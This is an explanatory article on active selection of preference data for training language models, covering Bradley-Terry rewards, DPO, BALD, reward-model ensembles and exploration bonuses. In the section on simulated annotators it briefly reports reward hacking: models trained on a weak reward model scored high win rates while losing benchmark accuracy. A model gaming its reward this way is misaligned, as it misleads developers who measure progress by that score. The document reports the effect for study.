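# Active selection of prompts and responses for language-model preference data

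## How preference data is collected and where selection enters

A pretrained language model can continue text from the web but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on preference data. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI system, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up one comparison. Collecting comparisons takes money or computing time, and some comparisons improve the model much more than others. Active selection means using the current model to choose which prompts and pairs of responses to have annotated. The usual alternative is to draw them at random.

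Active selection comes from active learning, in which a machine-learning system picks its own training examples, and from the statistical theory of experimental design. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat it as an allocation problem in which a developer with a limited budget must decide which comparisons to request, and from which annotators, to learn the most about what people prefer.

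### From a prompt to a trained model

In its plainest form, collection runs like this:

1. Draw a prompt from a pool.
2. Have a language model generate two or more responses to it.
3. Show two of them to an annotator.
4. Record the choice.
5. Train on the recorded choices.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgments, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only that choice, without a grade or a reason. Developers accept this limited information because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

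OpenAI's InstructGPT is the historical template for collecting preference data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank several outputs for each prompt, over a set of about 33,000 training prompts. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons. The team filtered its prompts by dropping near-duplicates, taking at most 200 from any one user and removing those with personal information. None of these rules used the model, so they don't count as active selection. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that collection and training can alternate, with new comparisons of the latest model's outputs used in the next round of training, although most of their own comparisons came from earlier models trained only on human demonstrations.

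### Turning choices into rewards

Training needs a link between a choice and a number. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes and that measures how good the response is. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

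$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the true margin. If the true margin is 0, the annotator has a 50 percent chance of picking either response. At a true margin of 2, the annotator picks the better response about 88 percent of the time and the weaker one about 12 percent of the time.

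The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore show the relative rewards of responses to the same prompt, but not their absolute level.

A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden numbers. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single score. Writing $\phi$ for its weights, $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, training minimizes

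$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected comparisons. The difference is now a predicted margin. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 2, the comparison contributes a loss of about 0.13. With a predicted margin of 0 the loss is 0.69, and with the chosen response behind by 2 it is 2.13. A label that confirms a confident prediction changes the reward model very little, while one that contradicts it changes a lot. Active selection tries to exploit this inequality, and the obvious difficulty is that it has to guess which labels will matter before anyone has supplied them.

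In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then trains against the reward model's scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and the average runs over prompts and the responses this model generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' response distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

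### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, there to make the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it is impractical. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry model never asks for anything except that difference. What remains is the implicit reward,

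$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was and negative when training has made it less so. Putting it in place of the reward model's score yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

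The implicit margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If $\beta$ is 0.2, an implicit margin of 2 requires a difference of 10, which means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the other by about 22,000. Over a response of a hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one by one), that is a shift of about 10 percent per token.

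DPO matters for selection because a model partway through DPO training can score any pair of responses, so there is no other network to train. Most early active selection methods chose data for reward models, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes methods made for the DPO pipeline as more recent.

### Where a choice can be made

The pipeline leaves four things open: the prompts, the candidate responses, the two responses that go on show, and the annotator.

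According to Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, developers commonly draw prompts uniformly at random from a pool, generate a pair of responses for each and send every pair to a human. They argue that this can waste labels, and prove it with a very large pool in which all prompts but one provide the same information. A small random sample will almost certainly miss the exception, and the resulting model gets that prompt wrong by a fixed amount. The example is artificial and judges the model by its worst prompt, so it shows that random selection can fail badly but not how often it does.

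For a given prompt, a developer can sample several responses from the model in training, which makes them on-policy, or collect them from many different models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) do the latter, with one response from each of 30 open-weight models. The number of possible pairs grows with the number of responses, from one pair for two responses to 435 for 30. Their system selects exactly one of these 435 pairs to compare for every prompt in the pool. They leave selection among prompts to future work.

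Annotators differ in care and expertise, and a developer with several of them can choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues model these differences by multiplying the true margin by a reliability factor for each annotator. If the true margin is 2, an annotator with a factor of 1 picks the better response 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an annotator with a factor of one half. Some methods they survey choose the comparison and the annotator together.

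### The active loop

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) sets out a loop for DPO that later work often takes as its starting point. Its models had under a billion parameters and are now old, but the mechanics have not changed. In one experiment, the task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. Each round began with a random draw of 4,000 review openings, and the current model wrote two completions for each. An acquisition function, which ranks unlabelled comparisons by how useful their labels are likely to be, scored all 4,000 pairs, and the 128 with the highest scores went to the annotator. Training then restarted from the model's original weights, using every comparison collected so far, and the newly trained model was used for generation and scoring in the next round. The loop stopped when the label budget ran out, which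 took six rounds for a budget of 768 comparisons.

The model wrote about 31 pairs for every one that an annotator saw. The loop uses more computing to reduce annotation, which is worthwhile only where judgments are more expensive than the computing. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on newer models, a cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection.

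The implicit margin also cannot rank anything before the first round of DPO, because the trained model and the reference model are still identical and every implicit reward is exactly zero. Muldrew and colleagues accordingly saw no discernible difference between their selection rules after the first 128 labels.

Melikidze and colleagues run a similar loop, but they choose pairs with a reward model that they retrain after each batch and use only for this purpose. The finished dataset is then used to train other models. Muldrew and colleagues instead choose pairs with the same model that the data is meant to improve.

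To test whether the scoring helps, experimenters rerun the loop with comparisons chosen at random, keeping the label budget and training procedure the same. For Muldrew and colleagues, this baseline amounts to ordinary DPO. The pool of responses varies between studies. Melikidze and colleagues choose any two of 30 responses, each from a different model, whereas Oh and colleagues choose from several responses by the model being trained. If a method beats random selection in one of these settings, that doesn't show that it would in the other.

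Random selection can be hard to beat. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which deals largely with games and robotics, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) concluded that uncertainty-based rules often seem to do better, but also noted cases in which random selection did about as well. Oh and colleagues found almost no gain in how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses.

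### Selecting before labelling, filtering afterwards

"Data selection" can mean choosing which comparisons to label or filtering comparisons that annotators have already judged. Selecting before labelling reduces annotation costs because the developer pays only for the chosen comparisons. Filtering after labelling saves only the compute needed to train on the discarded comparisons, though it may well produce a better model.

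The simplest way to distinguish selection rules is to count the judgments behind each training example, as Melikidze and colleagues do for the rules they compare. Random selection and the active rules need judgments on two responses per prompt. The recipe behind UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, needs four. A rule that pairs the best response with the worst needs judgments on all 30 candidates. For 60,000 prompts, that means 1.8 million judged responses, compared with 120,000 for random or active selection, to produce the same number of comparisons. Another rule needs no judgments because it always pairs a large model with a small one from the same family and treats the large model's response as better.

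Many papers blur the line between active learning and filtering data after annotation. Muldrew and colleagues point to RAFT, which ranks several responses per prompt and trains on the best. RAFT resembles active learning, but it consults the annotator about every response before discarding most of them. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews active learning as related work and offers criteria for finding informative samples "while filtering problematic ones", a phrase that could describe either operation.

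Experiments can also blur this distinction, for good practical reasons. Melikidze and colleagues computed the judge's scores for their whole prompt set in advance so that they could run many selection rules on the same data. Their active rules used only two of those scores per prompt. Someone who applied one of these rules could therefore make the saving they report, but the experiment itself did not.

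### Who supplies the judgment

Human annotators are the original source of preference data, and their labels are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project in which people picked the best of four outputs, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

In most experiments on active selection, a model provides the preference labels instead of a person. This model is either an AI judge, meaning a language model instructed to pick the better response, or a reward model trained earlier on human comparisons, which simulates a human annotator. Researchers use models partly because the responses are new in every round, so no existing dataset can contain labels for them, and partly because the experiments need so many labels. Muldrew and colleagues tested four selection rules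 on two tasks with nine random seeds each, which works out to about 46,000 labels for training, plus nearly 295,000 judgments to evaluate the models along the way.

They chose GPT-4 after a small check in which GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 each labelled the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its own verdict more than 90 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 only about 60 percent. To support using GPT-4 in place of human judges, they cited evidence from Rafailov and colleagues that it agrees with people on summaries about as often as people agree with each other. Melikidze and colleagues have a judge grade each response separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and count the one with the higher average as preferred. They say they aim to make controlled comparisons of selection rules at an affordable price, not to replace human judgment altogether.

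The choice of substitute can change the result. Oh and colleagues deliberately included a weak reward model among their annotators, alongside stronger ones and the GPT-5 family. Models trained on its labels often reached win rates above 90 percent against the starting model, with the same reward model as judge, but some of them lost over 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. They had learned to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, and an experimenter who looked only at the win rate would have mistaken this for progress.

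Simulated annotators can also be more consistent than people, which affects which comparisons are worth collecting. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response gives the same answer every time for a given pair, while people sometimes change their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this inconsistency can be informative, because under the Bradley-Terry model one can infer the size of the true margin between two responses from how often annotators pick the weaker one, but can infer only their order from perfectly consistent answers.

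## Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from close calls

The reward model's own uncertainty is an obvious basis for an acquisition function, but the model can give a response a 50 percent chance of winning for two different reasons. The two responses may be equally good, so that annotators would split evenly no matter how many labeled the pair. Or the training data may contain too few similar comparisons to show which response people prefer, in which case a handful of labels would settle the question.

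Uncertainty is epistemic if more labels would reduce it and aleatoric if they would not. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a drawing that a random person might classify as a rabbit or as a duck. A neural network gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's. If the drawing plainly shows one animal and the network has had too little training to recognize it, one person's answer predicts everyone else's. The network's 0.5 is the same in both cases, so only a prediction about several answers together can express the difference.

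The Bradley-Terry model makes the distinction exact for preference data. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, states the usual assumption that every response has one fixed true reward and all the randomness lies in the annotator's choice. Aleatoric uncertainty then depends only on the true reward margin between the two responses, and it is greatest at a margin of 0 and shrinks as the margin grows. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true margin. Some reward models instead let each reward vary randomly around an average, which flattens the logistic curve and pulls predictions toward 50 percent.

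### What entropy leaves out

The standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is goes by the name of entropy. If $p$ is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, about 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Because entropy depends only on $p$, it is the same whether $p = 0.5$ reflects a close call or ignorance. Distinguishing the two requires several reward models that all fit the existing labels about equally well. The models will give similar predictions on a new pair if those labels determine the answer, but their predictions can differ if the labels don't.

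Suppose that four equally plausible models predict the outcome of three comparisons:

| Predictions of the four models | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.0025 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.16 |

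The average prediction is 0.5 for all three comparisons, so an acquisition function based on entropy ranks them equally. But when all four models predict 0.5, every prediction indicates a close call, and a label would only record a chance outcome. When two models predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1, each prediction indicates a fairly clear choice and at least two of them are badly wrong, so this is the only one of the three comparisons worth labeling.

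The mutual information in the table measures this. With $K$ models, predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average prediction $\bar p$, it is

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k),$$

the total uncertainty minus the part that remains even if one takes a single model at its word. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named the score Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

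They arrived at it by asking which label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly means updating the model for each candidate and each possible label, then measuring the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of parameters. But mutual information is symmetric, so they could instead calculate how much the parameters reduce uncertainty about the label, which is easier to work with because it has only two possible values.

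We can check this by hand with the four models. Before the label, each has a probability of 1/4 of being the right one, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that two predict 0.9, two predict 0.1, and the annotator picks the first response. The models that predicted 0.9 gave this outcome nine times the probability that the others did, so by Bayes' rule their probabilities rise to 0.45 each and the others' fall to 0.05 each. The uncertainty drops by 0.53 bits to 1.47, matching the formula, and the average prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.82. If all four had predicted 0.5, every model's probability would have stayed at 1/4.

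Houlsby and colleagues argued that entropy alone goes wrong in classification because it keeps selecting queries near the decision boundary and in regions where the labels are noisy. Entropy is a safe substitute only if the noise is about the same everywhere, which isn't true of preference data, since some pairs are close calls and others are not.

The variance of the $p_k$ is a simpler score that splits total uncertainty in the same way. A yes-or-no outcome with an average prediction of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. If two models predict 0.9 and 0.1, their disagreement accounts for 0.16 of this and the annotator's own randomness for 0.09. The two scores usually agree but can rank comparisons differently. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as predictions of 0.01 and 0.21, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second. BALD gives more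 weight to disagreement near certainty, where a surprising label would rule out more.

Both scores measure the value of one label at a time, so the highest-scoring comparisons may all provide the same information. BatchBALD and BAL-PM address this problem. Both scores also depend entirely on the models' disagreement reflecting what the data leaves uncertain.

### The early record

The most direct way to get several reward models is to train each one separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. The researchers trained three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of these comparisons. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, they drew ten times as many as they needed and kept those on which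 the three predictions had the highest variance.

They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one of these tests, they replaced the variance rule with random selection. Choosing by disagreement had mixed results and made performance worse in some tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) later summarized the same experiments as showing an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Noisy labels can't explain the failures, since the annotator in these tests was a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward or reported a tie.

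Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation. One reason may be how they measured disagreement. According to *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which borrows the rule, the variance is computed from which option each model favors, ignoring the strength of its prediction. If a fraction $q$ of the models favor the first option, the score is $q(1-q)$. Three models can then produce only two scores, one when they all agree and one when they split two to one. In the table above, the comparison with predictions of 0.55 and 0.45 would get the same maximum score as the one with 0.9 and 0.1, although the first comparison's label is worth about one seventieth as much.

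Learning about rewards isn't the same as learning to behave better. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to ask for the feedback with the highest expected value, but left that to later work. Infomax and double Thompson sampling differ in a similar way, since infomax selects for the largest disagreement, while double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best.

Gleave and Irving applied ensembles to language models and got a clearly negative result. They used a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. To build each member of the ensemble, they copied a pretrained network of 417 million parameters, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tuned the whole network on its own resample of the comparisons. The algorithm could request 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons and chose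 the one with the highest score.

They tried three rules. Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison with a prediction closest to 50 percent, the variance rule chose the one with the highest variance across the ensemble, and Thompson sampling used one randomly chosen ensemble member at a time. Over five random seeds, no rule did significantly better than random selection. They explained uncertainty sampling's result by saying that close calls are common among summaries and vary enough from pair to pair to obscure the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The variance rule should not have had this problem.

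The test left little room for even the best selection to show a gain, because a model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labels only about 62 percent of the time. Gleave and Irving also pointed out that a fixed pool rules out making new, more informative pairs.

They then looked for the cause, and this analysis has held up better than their main result. They trained a reward model on all the human data and used it as a simulated annotator, drawing each label at random from its predicted probabilities. They therefore knew the true probability for every comparison and could measure the ensemble's error exactly. If disagreement is a good guide to ignorance, it should be high where the error is high. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and at best 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 percent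 of the variation in error.

### Why fine-tuned models fail to disagree

Gleave and Irving suspected the shared starting point. Their ensemble members began as copies of one network that differed only in the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into a score. Fine-tuning works with little data because the pretrained representation is already good and needs only small changes. If that representation fails to separate an accurate summary from a fluent but false one, every member is likely to miss the distinction and agree on the same wrong answer. Giving each member a different resample of the labels doesn't help much with this, and it made no significant difference in their experiments.

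This remained a conjecture, because they didn't compare their ensemble with one built from separately pretrained networks. A competing explanation is that small ensembles estimate variance badly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimate from $K$ members as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, assuming that the members are independent draws from a normal distribution. That is 71 percent for 5 members. By the same formula, it is 100 percent for the 3 predictors of Christiano and colleagues, so a rule that picks the highest variances will partly pick cases whose variance was overestimated by chance. But with 42 members the error falls to about 22 percent, and the correlation that Gleave and Irving measured was still only 0.36. Small ensemble size explains some of the failure, and the members' shared errors probably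 explain more.

As remedies, Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, or building uncertainty into pretraining. They also saw promise in methods that imitate an ensemble of thousands of models with little compute. The designs that *RewardUQ* treats as the most common use less compute and still start from a single pretrained model.

### Heads that start apart and stay apart

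One such design shares even more of the network than Gleave and Irving's. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the weights of a small language model, Gemini Nano, fixed during training. On top they placed ten separate heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units that turns the language model's representation into a reward. The language model, which takes most of the compute, runs only once per response to produce all ten rewards. Melikidze and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement, with the average of the heads' rewards as the predicted reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

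Both groups describe their ensembles as epistemic neural networks, a general format that Osband and colleagues introduced. Such a network takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed reference distribution. If the output changes when $z$ is redrawn for the same prompt and response, the change represents uncertainty that more data could resolve. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) shows that an ordinary ensemble fits this format if $z$ is a random whole number from 1 to $K$ that selects which member produces the output.

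The format also allows designs that need less computation. Osband and colleagues proposed the epinet, a small network that takes the main network's internal representation and a vector of random noise as input, and adds its output to the main prediction. One part of the epinet is trained, while another keeps its random initial weights, which guarantees some variation at the start of training. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, a network with an epinet was better at jointly predicting several labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

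What keeps the ten heads apart in the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|_2 + \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w \mid z) - r_\theta(x,y_l \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is a penalty that grows as the heads' weights, $\theta$, move away from their random starting values, $\tilde\theta$. The second is the ordinary reward-model loss, averaged over the heads. Training on the labels moves all ten heads toward the same predictions on comparisons like those in the data. On other comparisons, the heads keep their initial outputs, which are arbitrary and differ from head to head. The more usual penalty, which shrinks weights toward zero, would make the heads' predictions more alike even where there is no data to justify agreement.

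Dwaracherla and colleagues reduce $\lambda$ in proportion as labels accumulate, so the starting values count for less over time. *RewardUQ* uses a similar loss, with the distance squared, and adds a term that holds rewards near zero:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \big(r_k(x,y_w) + r_k(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

where $k$ is the head, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ the strength of the term. Since comparisons don't fix the absolute level of reward, one head may give two responses rewards of 1 and 0 while another gives them 11 and 10. The heads agree completely about the choice, but a system that measures uncertainty one response at a time would report a great deal of it. The variance of the predicted preference isn't open to this mistake.

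Giving the heads different starting points restores disagreement, but the heads still differ only in how they map the shared representation to a score. If the frozen model doesn't encode some quality of a response, disagreement between heads can't usefully measure uncertainty about that quality. Other designs vary the representation itself. One trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through all the layers, and treats each adapted model as a member of the ensemble. Another, used with DPO, repeatedly switches off a random part of the network's last internal representation and recomputes the implicit reward to measure how much it varies.

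A Bayesian linear head estimates reward uncertainty without an ensemble. If $v$ is the frozen model's representation of a response, the uncertainty of its reward is $\sqrt{v^\top H^{-1} v}$. The matrix $H$ is the sum of a constant term and one term for each comparison so far, computed from the difference between the two responses' representations. The uncertainty is larger when $v$ points in directions that earlier comparisons have not covered. This method needs no random starting values, but it too depends on the frozen representation.

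### Tests of calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, for example, the responses it gives a 70 percent chance of winning do win about 70 percent of the time. *RewardUQ* tests four designs for calibration: heads on a frozen model, LoRA adapters, dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. It groups predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual win rate, and averages the gaps. For two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the average gap was below 0.1 for every design. A second measure, which checks whether the actual rate falls outside the model's upper and lower bounds, was below 0.01.

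These numbers offer limited reassurance for active selection. The test of the bounds penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that gave bounds of 0 and 100 percent every time would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose each design's settings partly for good calibration on a validation set. Most importantly, calibration of the predictions concerns total uncertainty. Gleave and Irving's ensemble was well calibrated in that sense, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to its errors.

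*RewardUQ* therefore also scores how often a model is confidently right and confidently wrong, where "confidently" means that the intervals around the two responses' rewards don't overlap. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of design. On a general-purpose Qwen3 model, the two designs that rely on a frozen representation did worse than the LoRA and dropout designs, but they improved markedly on a version already fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons. That fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that the pretrained representation limits what an ensemble can express. A project that is short of labels in a new field may have no such fine-tuned model to start from. The study evaluates the quality of the estimates but doesn't use them to choose comparisons.

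Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a test more relevant to selection, measuring how well a reward model predicts several labels jointly, as in the rabbit and duck example. The four models that predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 together give an 82 percent chance that two annotators agree, whereas a single model that predicts 0.5 gives 50 percent. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the ten-head ensemble and a single-head model predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting them jointly. Close calls were common in this experiment, since the simulated annotator gave the same label twice only about 62 percent of the time on average. The result shows that the ensemble's disagreement is informative, but the single-head model was a weak baseline because it cannot link one label to another.

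A stricter test would compare predictions with the true probability for each pair, which would require asking many human annotators the same question. This is easier for tasks with checkable answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution, estimates the true chance of success by having a language model continue from each step eight times and counting the correct results. For open-ended preferences, Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels, because a pair that people would split 51 to 49 on and a pair they would split 99 to 1 on can both be recorded as a plain win for one side. They suggest asking AI annotators how confident they are and training on those confidence levels.

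Even when disagreement between judges is more than noise, it may reflect something other than what the selection is meant to find. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a procedure in which several AI judges score the same responses, and the prompts with the widest spread of scores go into DPO training. Those prompts may be the ones whose responses are longer or reach the length limit. Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards, and collecting more labels would not change that. The paper therefore lists control groups matched for length and for initial score as requirements for a confirmatory study.

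## Where the candidate responses come from

An acquisition function can rank only responses that already exist. If a model writes an excellent answer to a prompt once in a thousand attempts, a candidate set of two responses will contain one about 0.2 percent of the time, and a set of 30 about 3 percent. Otherwise, even a perfect selection rule cannot select one. A developer can widen the candidate set by drawing more samples, using other models, or changing how the model generates. These options differ in how much the responses vary in quality and in whether the model being trained would write them itself.

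### One model or several

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic papers most often sample both responses directly from the current model. Both responses are then on-policy, so the label applies to text the model produces, but they are often similar in quality. If the true rewards of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution, two random samples differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. Drawing more samples and pairing the best with the worst therefore gives a larger difference in quality while keeping both responses on-policy. This takes more compute and requires some way to score all the samples.

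An older checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the model, adds responses that are weaker on average. The current model might still produce some of them, though less often as training goes on. If the current model has improved a lot, its own response is nearly always preferred, so the label is predictable.

A pool of different models, such as the 30 that Melikidze and colleagues used, gives the widest range of quality and style. According to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), data collected independently of the model in training is easier to obtain, because public datasets exist, and its diversity often helps. But the model in training may be very unlikely to write either response, in which case the label gives little information about that model's mistakes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) object in *Self-Exploring Language Models*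 that collecting data this way doesn't account for what would improve the model most.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared on-policy pairs with mixed ones over three rounds of training. Both responses in an on-policy pair came from the current model, while a mixed pair had one response from the previous round's model and one from the original reference model. The final win rates were close, at 92.5 and 91.7 percent, but the average reward was 0.21 with on-policy pairs and −2.63 with mixed pairs. The researchers suggest that a response from the reference model often makes the comparison too easy. The test doesn't isolate that cause, because the mixed pairs also took their stronger response from an older model. On-policy candidates may also reduce the benefit of active selection, since Oh and colleagues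 found random selection hard to beat with such candidates.

### What developers have documented

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), in 14 weekly batches. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was. As improved versions of the model supplied the responses, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed this to annotators increasingly having to choose between two equally good responses. It also brought in new annotators and more multi-turn conversations over the same period, which could have affected the ratings.

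*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process over six rounds. For each prompt, Meta drew one response from each of two models it had trained for the project, using different data mixtures and methods. Some models were stronger at particular skills, such as writing code. This gave more variety than two samples from one model. Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. That division makes sense if a reward model benefits from a wide range of responses and DPO benefits from responses close to what the current model writes.

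Some of the Llama 3 comparisons have a third response, an edited version of the preferred one, which ranks above both originals. With editing, the best response no longer has to be one that a model generated, but editing takes more work than choosing between two responses.

Other developers have disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' publications, found that crowdworkers wrote messages directly to Anthropic's models in its 2022 work, and that the datasets released with that work contain about 160,000 comparisons. The survey found no further information on how Anthropic chose prompts for its later models, and no figures for the amount of preference data.

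### Exploration bonuses

A model that samples in the ordinary way finds new kinds of answers only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. Their example has one prompt and two possible responses, and the reference model hardly ever gives the better one. In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current model, gets a label and retrains. It can miss the better response for about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Xie and colleagues constructed the example to be hard, but it shows that a selection rule cannot help while the better response is missing from the candidate set.

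Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, one response comes from the current model and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)\Big].$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. The second is the exploration bonus, with strength $\alpha$. The bonus makes the reference model's responses less probable, whether they won or lost their comparisons. Since probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more probable.

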